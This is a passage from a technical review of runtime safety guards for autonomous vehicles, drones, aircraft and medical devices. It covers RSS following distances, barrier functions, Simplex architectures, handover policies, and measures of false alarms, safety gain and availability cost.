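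However, the formula can fail if the follower can brake harder than the leader, as Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) found in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*. In an example from Althoff and Lösch's *Can Automated Road Vehicles Harmonize with Traffic Flow*, the leader is 20 metres ahead, travels at 20 metres per second and brakes at 3 metres per second squared. The follower travels at 30 metres per second, reacts after one second and brakes at 10 metres per second squared. If the follower does not accelerate during its reaction time, the formula requires a gap of only about 8 metres, because the stopping distances alone would put the follower almost 12 metres behind the leader. But the follower would hit the leader after 1.8 seconds, while both are still moving.

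The original proof excluded this case by assumption, so it was not wrong. But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest that a robotic car could use a higher value for its own braking than a human driver would. An engineer who did that for a car following a truck with weak brakes could calculate too short a gap. Koopman and colleagues added a second equation for such cases.

### Which drivers would fail the test

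At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a gap of 83 metres is 2.8 seconds and a gap of 21 metres is 0.7 seconds. *Distance-related behaviour on motorways* (2024), by the German insurers' accident research group, UDV, reports gaps between vehicles timed from drone footage. On three-lane sections, among about 16,000 vehicles travelling at 100 to 110 km/h, 16% followed at less than one second, 33% at one to two seconds and 17% at two to three.

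The 83-metre rule would flag every driver less than two seconds behind the vehicle ahead and most of those between two and three seconds behind, or about six vehicles in ten. It would even flag a driver who followed the usual German advice to leave a gap in metres of half the speedometer reading, which is 54 metres at this speed.

The 21-metre rule would flag only some of the 16% of drivers who follow at less than a second. In *Adaptive Distance Control*, Lich, Schlender and colleagues recorded the shortest gap left by each of 89,139 cars on six German motorways. The most common gap was about 0.9 seconds. Roughly one car in four went below 1.0 second and one in twelve below 0.6, so the rule's 0.7-second limit would catch the closest tailgaters. It would also accept some illegal driving, because German drivers can be penalised for following at less than 0.9 seconds.

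These comparisons are rough because they assume both vehicles travel at the same speed. A driver needs a larger gap when closing in on the car ahead and a smaller one when falling back.

Nearly all of the flagged moments would be false alarms in the sense that the leader did not brake hard and nothing happened, but that doesn't make the gaps safe. According to UDV, insufficient distance accounted for 6,971 of the 23,190 driving errors recorded on German motorways in 2022, or about 30%. Measured gaps show how often a rule would interrupt ordinary traffic, but they don't show what distance is safe.

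Althoff and Lösch reached a more hopeful conclusion about whether automated cars could keep a safe distance without disrupting traffic. They used 2005 recordings of several thousand vehicles on American roads to calculate what share were following too closely for a human who reacts in two seconds and for a machine that reacts in 0.3 seconds. They left out vehicles with more than five times the safe distance. On US Highway 101 the share was 61% for the human and 1.1% for the machine, and on a boulevard in Los Angeles it was 52% and 3.3%.

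Quick reactions explain the change within their study, but the low final figures also depend on the assumption that both cars brake equally hard, at 8 metres per second squared. Their formula then requires a gap of only 9 metres between two cars travelling at 30 metres per second. If the follower could be sure of braking at only 4 metres per second squared, the same reasoning would require 65 metres, and many more vehicles would fail.

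Their data also show violations that careful driving cannot prevent. On Highway 101, 14% of the gaps just after another vehicle had merged in front were too short even for the machine. A guard on the following car therefore has to respond to states outside its calculated safe set that the car did not cause.

### Where the excess caution comes from

Most of the 83 metres comes from the worst-case assumption about how hard the leader can brake. If the leader could brake only as hard as the follower, at 4 metres per second squared, the required gap would fall to 27 metres. Without any limit on the leader's braking, the designers would have to assume that every car ahead could stop instantly, and the gap would grow to 139 metres.

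Pedestrians raise a similar problem. Koopman and colleagues point out that a child could run out from behind any parked car, but that assuming every parked car hides a child would cause permanent gridlock.

Designers of industrial robots make a comparable calculation under ISO/TS 15066, an international specification for robots that work near people. They add up how far a person could walk and how far the robot could move before it stops, with allowances for errors in measured position. If the sensors do not measure the person's speed, the designers have to assume the person is walking straight towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second. If the robot takes half a second to react and stop, this assumption adds 80 centimetres to the required separation, even when the person is walking away.

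*Delay* adds a lot to the safe distance at high speed. In the 83-metre example, each additional tenth of a second of reaction time adds about 5.5 metres. It would add only 3 metres without the assumption that the follower is still accelerating. Delay matters more if part of the driving software runs on a computer outside the car. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies the RSS distances to such services and includes response time as an input.

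*Sensing error* also enlarges the gap. If the sensor can misjudge distance by two metres, the guard has to treat every gap as two metres shorter than measured. If the sensor can overestimate the speed of the car ahead by one metre per second, the guard has to add nearly four more metres, because a slower car needs less road to stop. Averaging many readings reduces ordinary noise, but Koopman and colleagues doubt that a car has time to collect enough of them to make dangerous errors as rare as one in a billion hours.

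The RSS proof assumes the measurements are correct. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat perception separately. They expect about 100,000 hours of recorded driving to be enough to support a rate of one fatality in a billion hours, because at least two independent subsystems would detect each object. That claim depends on the subsystems failing independently, which is hard to establish for learned perception.

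*Crude dynamics* cause the largest differences. The RSS formula describes a car's brakes with a single number, but real braking depends on the tyres, the temperature of the brakes, the slope of the road and whether the car is turning. Koopman and colleagues calculated the required gap at 25 metres per second under different conditions. It is about 40 metres if both cars can brake well on a dry road, and 727 metres if the follower is on ice and the leader has excellent grip. A guard with one setting for all roads and weather would have to require a gap close to the longer one, and Koopman and colleagues doubt that other road users would tolerate a kilometre between cars on a warm summer day.

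Finally, a guard that considers only one escape manoeuvre has to act while that manoeuvre still works, even if another would work later. A car travelling at 30 metres per second needs 56 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared. If it can accelerate sideways at 4 metres per second squared, it shifts two metres in one second while covering only 30 metres of road. A guard that can steer as well as brake could therefore wait longer when the next lane is clear.

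Designers often accept this loss because a single fixed manoeuvre is easier to verify and for people to predict. Hobbs and colleagues report that the F-16's ground-avoidance system has one recovery manoeuvre, which rolls the wings level and then pulls up, while a related system for avoiding other aircraft considers nine. With several options, a guard can wait to intervene until the last remaining one is about to become unavailable.

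The calculation also assumes that the worst cases happen together. The 83-metre gap is enough even if the leader makes a panic stop while the follower is accelerating and the follower's brakes are at their weakest. Each of these is uncommon, and the combination is much rarer, but a rule that guarantees no collisions within its bounds has to cover it.

The rule still doesn't cover some events. A boulder that drops onto the road can stop the leader faster than any brakes. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), a later introduction to the method, limits the rule's scope with an explicit "no comet" assumption. Koopman and colleagues add three more cases: brakes that fail during the emergency stop, a road that ices over suddenly, and a leader that swerves aside to reveal a much slower vehicle.

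### Reachable sets and barrier functions

A drone in gusty wind or a car on a curve has no convenient formula for its safe set, so engineers need more general methods. The example of the car and the wall can show how two of them work.

The first method calculates a *reachable set*, which contains every state the system could get into over a certain time, given everything that is uncertain. Suppose the car is 30 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second, and its brakes deliver between 7 and 8 metres per second squared. The primary system issues a command to hold that speed for another tenth of a second, which would leave the car 28 metres from the wall. The guard calculates everywhere the car could stop if the fallback took over at that point. The stopping distance would be between 25 and 28.6 metres, so the set includes the wall, and the guard rejects the command. If the brakes were known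 to deliver 8, the guard would allow the command.

The second method uses a *control barrier function*. This is a formula, h, whose value is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. For the car,

h = distance to the wall − v² / 2b,

where b is the braking that the car is sure to manage. In effect, h is the number of metres to spare. The guard does not simulate the future. It limits how fast h may fall, and the limit tightens as h approaches zero:

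rate of change of h ≥ −αh.

The designers choose the constant α. The value of h may fall no faster than α times its current value, so h can approach zero but never become negative.

With b at 7 and α at 1 per second, the rule is stricter the closer a car travelling at 20 metres per second is to the wall. At 50 metres, the car may still accelerate by up to 0.5 metres per second squared. At 40 metres it has to brake at 3 or more, and at 30 metres at 6.5 or more. A larger α would let the car come closer before the guard restricted it, but would require harder braking later. As Llanes, Abate and Coogan explain in *Safety from Fast, In-the-Loop Reachability with Application to UAVs*, the guard can pick the permitted command closest to the primary system's command, so it leaves commands alone when the system is far from the edge.

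The barrier condition is quick to check, but somebody first has to find a suitable h. The machine must always be able to carry out a command that satisfies the condition. For the car, h must therefore account for braking distance. A function that measured only the distance to the wall would still be positive two feet from it at 100 miles an hour.

Finding h, or calculating a reachable set exactly, becomes much harder as the number of variables grows. A computer could map the car's safe set by testing 10,000 combinations of 100 distances and 100 speeds. Llanes and colleagues' model of two drones moving in a vertical plane has eight variables, so a grid with 100 values of each would have ten quadrillion points. There are more efficient methods than a grid, but Hobbs and colleagues say that methods for describing a safe set in advance generally do not scale to complex systems, and that the sets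 they produce may be far smaller than the true one.

Llanes and colleagues therefore calculate a box, made up of a lower and an upper bound on each of the eight numbers at a given moment if the fallback were in control. A single simulation with twice as many variables provides both bounds, and a theorem guarantees that the box contains every state the drones could reach under the assumed disturbances. The guard then checks whether, at some moment within its prediction period, the whole box will fit inside a small region already proved safe. If it will, the drones may carry on, even if they are currently outside that region.

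The calculation took less than five milliseconds, and choosing a command took less than one, so the guard could update its command 100 times a second. In a flight test, an unsafe controller directed both drones to the same point, but the guard kept them apart.

Using boxes is faster but makes the guard more cautious, because a box includes combinations that cannot occur. For example, if two drones hover three metres apart in a wind that will push both east by the same amount, somewhere between zero and two metres, they will stay three metres apart. But a box treats their movements as independent, so it includes a case in which the western drone moves two metres and the eastern one does not move, leaving a gap of one metre. If the drones have to stay at least two metres apart, the guard intervenes unnecessarily.

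A longer prediction can make the guard less cautious, because the fallback has more time to reach the small safe region and the guard can accept more starting states. But Hobbs and colleagues note that longer predictions are more sensitive to noise. If the designers widen the error bounds to allow for that, the calculated set of possible states also grows, which can make the guard more cautious.

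### Taking the bounds from data

Each of these methods needs bounds from an outside source. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set the RSS values, because assuming that other cars can brake harder makes the guarantee hold more often but also makes the car drive more defensively. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, part of the documentation for a software version of RSS, describes its values as "only suggestions and open for discussion".

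Designers can instead measure what drivers do. Huang, Elli and colleagues, in *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety*, propose a method for setting the RSS values from recordings of ordinary driving. If recordings showed that lead cars almost never brake harder than 6 metres per second squared, replacing 8 with 6 in the earlier example would reduce the required gap from 83 to 64 metres.

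The proof would still be valid, but it would cover stops only up to the new braking limit instead of the old one. If a leader braked at 8 metres per second squared while the follower was 64 metres behind, and everything else was as bad as the rule allows, the follower would hit the stationary leader at about 12 metres per second, or 27 mph. The designers would therefore need evidence of how rarely leaders exceed the new limit.

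Data can provide such evidence only up to a point. If no leader has exceeded the bound in a million hard stops, there is about a 50% chance that none will in the next million, by Littlewood and Strigini's formula. Recordings of ordinary driving also contain few hard stops, which are the events that matter most. The vehicles change too. Koopman and colleagues mention that owners can fit better brakes or tyres, and that some cars on public roads can probably brake at more than 1 g (9.8 metres per second squared), although most are not designed to.

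They object to proofs that treat a limit as certain when it is only probably true, which they say "simply buries the problem". They would rather keep strict bounds for each of many micro-ODDs and treat the car's choice of micro-ODD as the uncertain part.

Better information about the guarded car can reduce the gap without any new assumption about other drivers. If the follower could be relied on to brake at 6 metres per second squared instead of 4, the required gap would fall from 83 to 42 metres, even with the leader braking at 8. Koopman and colleagues suggest that a car could test its brakes periodically by applying them. But a test on one stretch of road does not show how well the car will brake on the next. In their example, the leader brakes on a strip that other tyres have cleared of snow, while the follower, slightly to one side, is on ice.

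## Choosing what the guard does when it intervenes

The safe limit depends on the fallback, so designers have to choose the fallback before they can calculate the limit. Their choice also determines how disruptive a false alarm is. It may have almost no effect if the guard only trims a steering command slightly, but it can end the day's work if the guard shuts the machine down.

All else equal, designers prefer the mildest response, but it is usually harder to justify than a harsher one. To justify stopping a car, they mainly need to know how well its brakes work and whether it can safely stay where it stops. For a small correction, they also have to show that the next correction will be available when the car needs it.

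### Changing the command as little as possible

The mildest kind of guard leaves the primary system in charge and only edits its commands. Hobbs and colleagues call this *active set invariance filtering*. At each step, the filter finds the permitted command u that minimises

‖u − u_des‖²,

where u_des is the command the primary system asked for, and the permitted commands are those that satisfy the barrier condition.

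Engineers have to prove that the permitted commands keep the system in the safe set and that the filter will always have at least one to choose from. Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a backup controller ready anyway, in case the filter's calculation finds no solution.

To intervene this gently, the filter has to act early. In the earlier example of a car approaching a wall at 20 metres per second, the filter starts slowing the car about 49 metres from the wall, while a guard that brakes fully at the last safe moment waits until about 29 metres. If the primary system had been going to brake at 35 metres, the filter would have intervened needlessly and the cruder guard would not have intervened at all. But the filter would only have slowed the car gradually, whereas any needless intervention by the cruder guard is an emergency stop.

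A filter suits the Robotarium, a laboratory that lets outside researchers run their own programs on its small robots. Checking every program in advance would take the staff too long, and an experiment is useful only if the robots do nearly what the program tells them. The laboratory's filter therefore changes the commands only as much as needed to prevent collisions. It can do this because the laboratory plans with a model of the robots' motion that is simple enough for engineers to work out the safe set beforehand.

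### Slowing down before stopping

A guard can also reduce speed to make the situation less urgent. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) presents a demonstration by the avionics company Collins Aerospace in which a neural network steers an aircraft on the ground, using camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline of the runway or taxiway. The guard has to keep the aircraft on the pavement, but the designers also required it to minimise unnecessary stops on the runway, where a stationary aircraft obstructs other traffic.

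The guard has three commands: NORMAL, SLOW and HALT. It chooses between them based on where the aircraft is now and where it would stop if it braked.

Slowing down shortens the stopping distance. At half the speed, an aircraft needs about a quarter of the distance to stop, so one that was close to the limit may have room to spare again. Slowing down also gives the network more time, in which it may improve its estimate, and the guard's own measurements may become more certain. If the problem clears up, the aircraft can return to normal speed without having stopped.

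However, SLOW is not enough on its own, because an aircraft heading for the grass will still reach it at walking pace. Engineers therefore have to show that HALT will work from every state the aircraft might reach while slowing down, including those where it has drifted further from the centreline. A needless SLOW adds some seconds of taxiing, while a needless HALT blocks the runway.

The Collins guard avoids some halts by having more than one way to measure the aircraft's position:

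- It normally integrates the velocity from GPS.
- If GPS is unavailable or has the larger error, it finds the centreline with conventional image processing.
- If neither works, it integrates acceleration from the inertial sensors, starting from the last good estimate.

A guard with only one of these would have to stop the aircraft whenever that source failed. Another monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the network's training data, and the guard uses the result to decide when the aircraft can recover from a temporary SLOW or HALT.

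The engineers trained the network badly to provoke errors. They trained one version only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. The guard intervened and maintained safety in both cases. These were individual demonstration runs, and Cofer does not report how many stops SLOW avoided, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

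### Switching to a simpler controller

In a Simplex arrangement, the guard takes control away from the primary system altogether. The primary system is the *advanced controller*, the fallback is a simpler *baseline controller*, and a *decision module* chooses between them. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, describe the cycle, which repeats many times a second:

1. The advanced controller reads the state of the system and proposes a command.
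2. The decision module predicts the state that the command would produce one time step later.
3. It checks whether that state is in the *recoverable region*, the safe set for this particular baseline.
4. If so, the system carries out the command. If not, the baseline takes over.

Looking one step ahead is enough because the check repeats. If the system starts inside the recoverable region, any command that passes the check leads to another state inside it, and the baseline, by definition, keeps the system there. The system therefore stays in the region no matter what the advanced controller proposes.

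Phan and colleagues tested this on a simulated rover, a disc 20 centimetres across that has to reach a target while staying at least 20 centimetres from obstacles. Its baseline starts by braking. At its top speed of 0.8 metres per second, the rover needs another 20 centimetres to stop, and the designers add one centimetre for obstacles that bulge into the gaps between its sensors. The decision module therefore rejects any command that would leave the rover at top speed with less than 41 centimetres of clearance. At half that speed, the limit is 26 centimetres.

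The engineers have to prove that, starting from any state in the region, the baseline keeps the system safe for as long as it stays in control. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, complain that many papers skip this step and assume a verified baseline and correct switching logic. When they do the verification themselves, accumulated over-approximation makes the proven region too small, so the decision module switches more often than necessary.

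To fix this, they enlarge the region during operation. When a command would take the system outside it, their software tries to prove that the baseline could also keep the system safe from there. If the proof succeeds, the software adds the new states to the region and lets the command through. They tried this on a simulated racing car whose baseline steers to the middle of the track and stops. In 15,000 control cycles, or seven and a half laps, the baseline intervened between 123 and 268 times, depending on how large an area the software tried to prove at once. If each intervention lasted one cycle, the advanced controller was in control about 98% to 99% of the time.

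Each new proof took up to a second, though, while the ordinary check took about 10 milliseconds. A real car can't wait a second before steering. Maderbacher and colleagues suggest that such a system temporarily switch to the baseline and finish the proof in the background, so that the same state causes no intervention next time.

Verifying the baseline also assumes that the machine is in working order. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how the system responds to commands, so the original Simplex design may no longer work. For example, a controller that can hold an intact aircraft steady may be unable to do so if the rudder jams.

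A needless switch disrupts the task less when the baseline can do more of the job. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish a *recovery controller*, which only gets the system out of danger, from a *reversionary controller*, which can still finish the task, but less well. The older control laws in the Boeing 777 are reversionary, and the aircraft can keep flying under them. The rover's baseline only does recovery. After stopping, it turns the rover to a randomly chosen safe heading and drives off, which may well take it away from the target.

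### Checking a plan instead of a controller

*Black-Box Simplex* removes the need to verify the baseline in advance. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) introduces the method for cyber-physical systems (computer-controlled machines). The baseline proposes a complete recovery plan, a sequence of commands ending in a state where the system can safely remain. The guard always keeps one plan it has already checked.

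Suppose a drone is flying towards a building, and the guard has stored a checked plan that would bring it to a hover. The advanced controller proposes flying on for another tenth of a second. The baseline computes a new plan for reaching a hover from where that command would leave the drone. The guard simulates the command followed by the new plan. If the drone stays clear of the building throughout, the guard allows the command and replaces the old plan with the new one. Otherwise, it discards both the command and the new plan and starts carrying out the old one.

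A bad plan cannot cause a collision in this scheme, because the guard only carries out plans that pass its check. The baseline can therefore be a neural network or a complicated optimisation program that nobody could verify. The engineers still have to assure the checking program, its simulation model and the claim that the final state is safe. They also need enough computing power to check a whole plan every cycle, whereas ordinary Simplex only has to look one step ahead.

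A poor baseline can still cause false alarms. If a safe plan exists but the baseline fails to find it, the guard rejects a harmless command. An unreliable baseline makes a Black-Box Simplex system less useful, whereas in ordinary Simplex a faulty baseline can make the system unsafe.

*Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* presents two case studies with controllers of this kind. In one, model-predictive control, which repeatedly plans ahead by optimisation, keeps a group of robots safe as they move around each other. In the other, neural networks prevent collisions among groups of F-16s, even though the networks occasionally produce unsafe commands.

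### Handing control back

According to Phan and colleagues, the original Simplex designs disabled the advanced controller after one unsafe command and kept it off until a person re-enabled it. A controller that has just proposed something dangerous may do so again, and nothing in those designs corrected it in the meantime. But under this policy, a single false alarm would leave the rover wandering under its baseline controller for the rest of the mission.

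The opposite policy is to hand control back as soon as the alarm condition clears, which Hobbs and colleagues call an *unlatched* design. Control can then alternate rapidly between the advanced controller and the baseline, which is called *chatter*. Maderbacher and colleagues saw this in a simulation of two connected water tanks. The advanced controller always kept the inflow open, and when the tanks were nearly full, the baseline had to keep closing it to prevent an overflow. The water never went over the limit, but a real valve might wear out quickly. Hobbs and colleagues mention wear on moving parts, interruptions to other equipment and unpleasant jolts for passengers as possible effects of chatter.

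A *latched* design holds the fallback until the system meets a separate release condition. The guard may hold it for a fixed time, until the system reaches a particular position, or until a human operator approves the release. The F-16's ground-avoidance system, for instance, holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft's path is clear.

Phan and colleagues' Neural Simplex design makes the condition for returning control stricter than the condition for taking it. The rover's guard takes control at 41 centimetres of clearance at top speed but returns it only at 81. The rover can cover the extra 40 centimetres in five time steps, so the neural controller cannot trigger the guard again for at least four steps, or 0.4 seconds. In other experiments, the guard simulated the neural controller's next actions and returned control only if they would not cause another intervention within a set period. Phan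 and colleagues contrast this simulation with an earlier robotics framework, which returned control only if the system would be safe for two steps whatever the controller did. That rule is more cautious than necessary when the controller would behave well.

The return condition does not affect the safety proof, because the decision module keeps checking every command after the handover. Designers can therefore adjust the condition purely to make the system more useful.

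Neural Simplex also tries to improve the neural controller before returning control to it. While the baseline is in control, the neural controller keeps generating commands, but the system does not execute them. Instead, it retrains the controller on those commands, with a large penalty for any that the guard would have rejected.

The rover's guard intervened in 456 of 10,000 runs. The baseline was in control for 70,974 time steps in total, probably about 5% of all the driving. That averages roughly 16 seconds for each run with an intervention, slightly longer than a typical complete run.

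Retraining the neural controller reduced the number of interventions. Phan and colleagues ran the controller alone from the same 1,000 starting points before and after retraining. Before, it would have triggered the guard in 100 runs and it reached the target in 865. After, it would have triggered the guard in 8 and it reached the target in 970. The 12 obstacles stayed in the same places during training and testing, so the improvement may be smaller when obstacles are in new places, but the guarantee doesn't depend on it.

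#### Softer handovers

A second taxiing system uses a different method to avoid switching away from AI too early. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) describes a design, tested in a flight simulator, with two neural networks that estimate the distance to the centreline. One network has a small bias when the aircraft is on one side of the line. The other does better there but makes substantial errors far out on the opposite side. If the active network performs badly, the guard switches to the other if it suits the current conditions, and otherwise to the assured fallback.

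Switching to another network should avoid some needless fallbacks, but it relies more on the guard choosing correctly. The replacement network is also unassured. The guard chooses it using a statistical map, made from simulator runs, of where each network works well. An error in the map could switch the aircraft from one bad estimate to another.

He and Schumann also require that the guard not bounce between the alternatives, and that no handover jolt the aircraft hard enough to damage it. Their switch can phase one controller out gradually. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) develops a similar idea, in which the system carries out a weighted mixture of the two controllers' commands:

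C = W₁C_AC + W₂C_BC,

where C_AC comes from the advanced controller and C_BC from the baseline. Ordinary Simplex sets the weights to 1 and 0 and then abruptly reverses them. The paper gives pacemakers as a case where such a jump could matter, because they are sensitive to minute changes in control.

However, the baseline's proof does not cover a mixture of its commands and the advanced controller's. If the advanced controller wants to pass a tree on the left and the baseline wants to pass it on the right, averaging their steering commands leads straight into the tree. Engineers have to verify the blended command itself, or finish the blending while the baseline could still recover from its effects.

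Alternating between two controllers can produce growing oscillations, even if each controller is stable alone and every switch is clean. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) therefore covers design considerations for stability as well as safety.

### Stopping and shutting down

Stopping is the simplest response to justify for a system that can stand still. Engineers need a bound on the braking distance and an argument that the resting place is safe. A needless stop wastes time, and on a road it can cause a rear-end collision.

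Shutting down goes further, because the guard can then no longer influence what happens next. Engineers have to show that the system will do no harm when left alone. Phan and colleagues' second example is an artificial pancreas, which measures a diabetic patient's blood sugar and delivers insulin. Too much insulin can push blood sugar dangerously low, and the device cannot take a dose back. Its baseline can only switch off the pump, so the guard must do this early enough that the insulin already in the body will not take blood sugar below 4 millimoles per litre.

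That proof covers only low blood sugar. The safe range also has an upper limit of 11 millimoles per litre, and a patient who gets no insulin will eventually exceed it. A false alarm can therefore harm the patient if the guard shuts the pump off and leaves it off. To prevent this, the design returns control to the neural controller once a simulation shows that it would not trigger the guard again within ten time steps.

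Sha gives the related example of a pump that lets surgical patients give themselves painkillers, which can be lethal in excess. The patient is the unverifiable component. A guard that correctly refuses a dose prevents an overdose, but a false alarm leaves the patient in pain. At the other extreme, Hobbs and colleagues note that many false alarms are acceptable in an elevator because people can nearly always take the stairs.

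An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so it may have to circle instead. Hobbs and colleagues point out that such a circle is a very narrow target. A small gust pushes the aircraft off it, so engineers also need a controller that brings the aircraft back, or a wider region around the circle that they can prove safe. The aircraft must also land before it runs out of fuel.

Spacecraft are an unusual exception. A craft close to another one in orbit can follow certain ellipses around it without using its engine. Shutting the engine down is a good fallback if the craft's ellipse stays far enough from the other craft, but it guarantees a crash if the two are on a collision course.

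### When the response is the hazard

A manoeuvre that is safe in the guard's model can still do damage if the model leaves out something nearby. Hobbs and colleagues use *innocuity* for the requirement that a guard's action have no unacceptable effect on the larger system. If two robots are physically connected, a sudden evasive movement by one may break both. The F-16's ground-avoidance system must not pull up while the aircraft is refuelling from a tanker, and it must not prevent a landing, which is a deliberate approach to the ground.

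Separate guards can also conflict. For example, diving to avoid another aircraft is a poor choice at low altitude. Designers can build one integrated guard that picks a manoeuvre that avoids both dangers, but Hobbs and colleagues say that this adds a lot of cost and time. Alternatively, they can keep the guards separate, which makes each easier to verify, and add a rule for conflicts. One such design deals with the most critical danger first, as a human pilot would. If an aircraft is about to hit the ground and also about to leave its permitted airspace, it avoids the ground and may cross the boundary. That is presumably the right order, but it means the aircraft is no longer guaranteed to stay inside its permitted airspace.

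Designers usually handle these cases with *interlocks*, conditions under which the guard must not intervene. Each interlock prevents some harmful interventions but creates a new way to miss a hazard. If a faulty signal indicates that the aircraft is refuelling when it is diving, the guard does nothing. Engineers therefore have to assure the signals that block the guard as carefully as those that trigger it.

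## Counting false alarms

A false alarm can look the same afterwards as a successful rescue, because the guard's intervention changes what happens next. If a car's guard brakes because a pedestrian seems about to step into the road, and she stays on the kerb, she may never have meant to cross, or she may have stayed because the car was braking so hard. The car's records can't show which. A missed hazard, by contrast, usually leaves an accident to investigate.

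Anyone who reports a false-alarm rate has to decide what to count, and two reasonable choices can give very different rates for the same guard.

### What counts as false

False alarms caused by faulty inputs need a different fix from those caused by a conservative model. A better radar may keep a car from braking for a reflection off a metal bridge, but the car will still brake for empty boxes until somebody changes the guard's model.

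The FAA's *AC 25.1322-1* (2010), the US aviation regulator's guidance on cockpit warnings, treats these cases separately. Designers must prevent any alert that is "inappropriate or unnecessary", for example by suppressing it in phases of flight where it does not apply. For alerts caused by a failure of the alerting system, they must give the crew a way to turn off the noise or flashing light, and pilots must not be able to do this by accident or out of habit.

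An alarm can also be right about the danger but early. Whether that is a fault depends on how quickly the fallback works. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested an emergency brake on a simulated car. They counted every alert more than two seconds before a crash as false, because two seconds left enough time to brake. Two seconds' warning is useless for a device that delivers insulin, so *Quantitative Predictive Monitoring and Control for Safe Human-Machine Interaction* (2024) treats early alerts from a blood-sugar monitor as a merit. The proposed monitor warned of low blood sugar in adults an average of 23.9 minutes ahead, compared with 0.6 minutes for a simpler one.

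Chance makes false alarms even harder to count. Suppose a guard brakes whenever a collision has a 1% chance of happening, and its estimates are perfect. About 99 of every 100 stops will turn out to have been unnecessary, though each may have been sensible at the time. Engineers have to choose whether to judge an alarm by what would have happened without it or by how likely harm was when the guard acted. Judging by outcome is easier to check, but it counts a stop as a false alarm whenever no collision would have followed, even if the risk justified braking.

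### Settling a case afterwards

Engineers have several ways to estimate what would have happened without the intervention, and each has its own bias.

The cheapest way to count false alarms is to replay recorded sensor data through the guard and note when it would have intervened. The same recordings can be used to test every new version of the guard, but they show only what happened without its interventions. If the guard had braked the car at one junction, the car would have reached the next one later and met different traffic, so an alarm there in the replay might never have happened on the road.

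Engineers can also run the guard silently in a working vehicle, logging its alarms without letting it brake. This exposes it to real rain, dirt and sensor faults. A safety driver may prevent an accident by taking over, which can make a correct alarm look false, so someone has to check each takeover. The guard may also log the same danger repeatedly when one stop would have ended it. Because the guard never brakes, its false alarms cause no rear-end collisions, so the log omits one of their worst effects.

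A simulator can run the same situation with and without the guard. Terrosi and colleagues did this in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They drove each trip without the guard and recorded the car's actions. Then they replayed the trip and logged the guard's alerts, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before the crash. If they had let it brake throughout, an early false alarm could have delayed the car enough to avoid the hazard, and they would have credited the guard for a crash avoided by luck. Their method cannot count crashes that the guard causes, and the results of any simulation depend on how realistically its pedestrians and drivers behave.

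Finally, people can watch the recordings and judge whether each alarm was necessary. They may notice things that a scoring rule leaves out, such as a pedestrian's glance over her shoulder. But reviewers who know that nothing happened will tend to call the alarm unnecessary, and they may have a stake in the result. Bansal and colleagues, for instance, were judging their own lidar algorithm when they dismissed all its apparent misses. Using outside reviewers and showing them each recording only up to the alarm would reduce both problems.

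### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

A count of alarms does not show how much harm the guard prevented or how much useful work it stopped. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures that do. They start from two scores. The safety return, S, adds up how safe the system is at each moment after a decision, and the mission return, M, adds up how much of its task it gets done. Each measure is an average over the situations the system will meet, weighted by how often they occur:

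safety gain = average of (S with the guard − S without it)

residual hazard = average of (S with perfect perception − S with the guard)

availability cost = average of (M without the guard − M with it)

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the total hazard without a guard, so for a given primary system and test set, their sum should be the same for every guard.

In the simplest scoring, each case is either right or wrong. Suppose a detector makes errors on 200 of 1,000 images, and a guard rejects 90 of those errors and 240 of the 800 correct results. As shares of all the images, the safety gain is 0.09, the residual hazard is 0.11 and the availability cost is 0.24. In more familiar terms, the guard rejects 45% of the errors (90 of 200) and 30% of the correct results (240 of 800), and 27% of its rejections are justified (90 of 330).

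The results depend heavily on what S and M measure. Guerin and colleagues simulated a pedestrian who steps out from between parked cars, and ran the scene 53 times with camera problems such as smoke, sun glare and missing pixels. Their monitor stopped the car if the image contrast fell too low or if objects appeared implausibly from one frame to the next. They scored it in two ways:

| Scoring | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
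|---|---|---|---|
| Detector errors, frame by frame | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents prevented and driving time lost | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor looks excellent when scored frame by frame, but in the accident scoring it prevented half of the accidents and reduced availability by 80%. Much of the difference arises because the accident scoring keeps the car stopped after an alarm until the end of the run. A false alarm in the first second therefore loses nearly the whole trip, while the frame-by-frame scoring counts it as only one wrong frame. A guard that let the car drive on after a moment would have scored much better.

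A needless rejection can also reduce safety. Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2022), in *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing*, tested monitors that check possible landing places for a drone in trouble over a city. If the monitor rejects them all, the drone opens a parachute where it is, perhaps above a road. On images with a simulated fault that shifts pixels, the simplest monitor rejected 70% of the unsafe places and 14% of the safe ones, and raised the safety of the chosen place by 0.134 on a scale from 0 to 1. The most cautious monitor rejected 82% of the unsafe places and 27% of the safe ones, but raised safety by only 0.053.

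#### Finding a runway

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, applied the three measures to a neural network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They trained the network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. It made an error on 20.2% of the test images, by missing the runway, locating it too inaccurately or reporting one that was not there. They compared three monitors:

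- The ODD monitor checks that the aircraft's position and attitude are within the limits of a normal approach.
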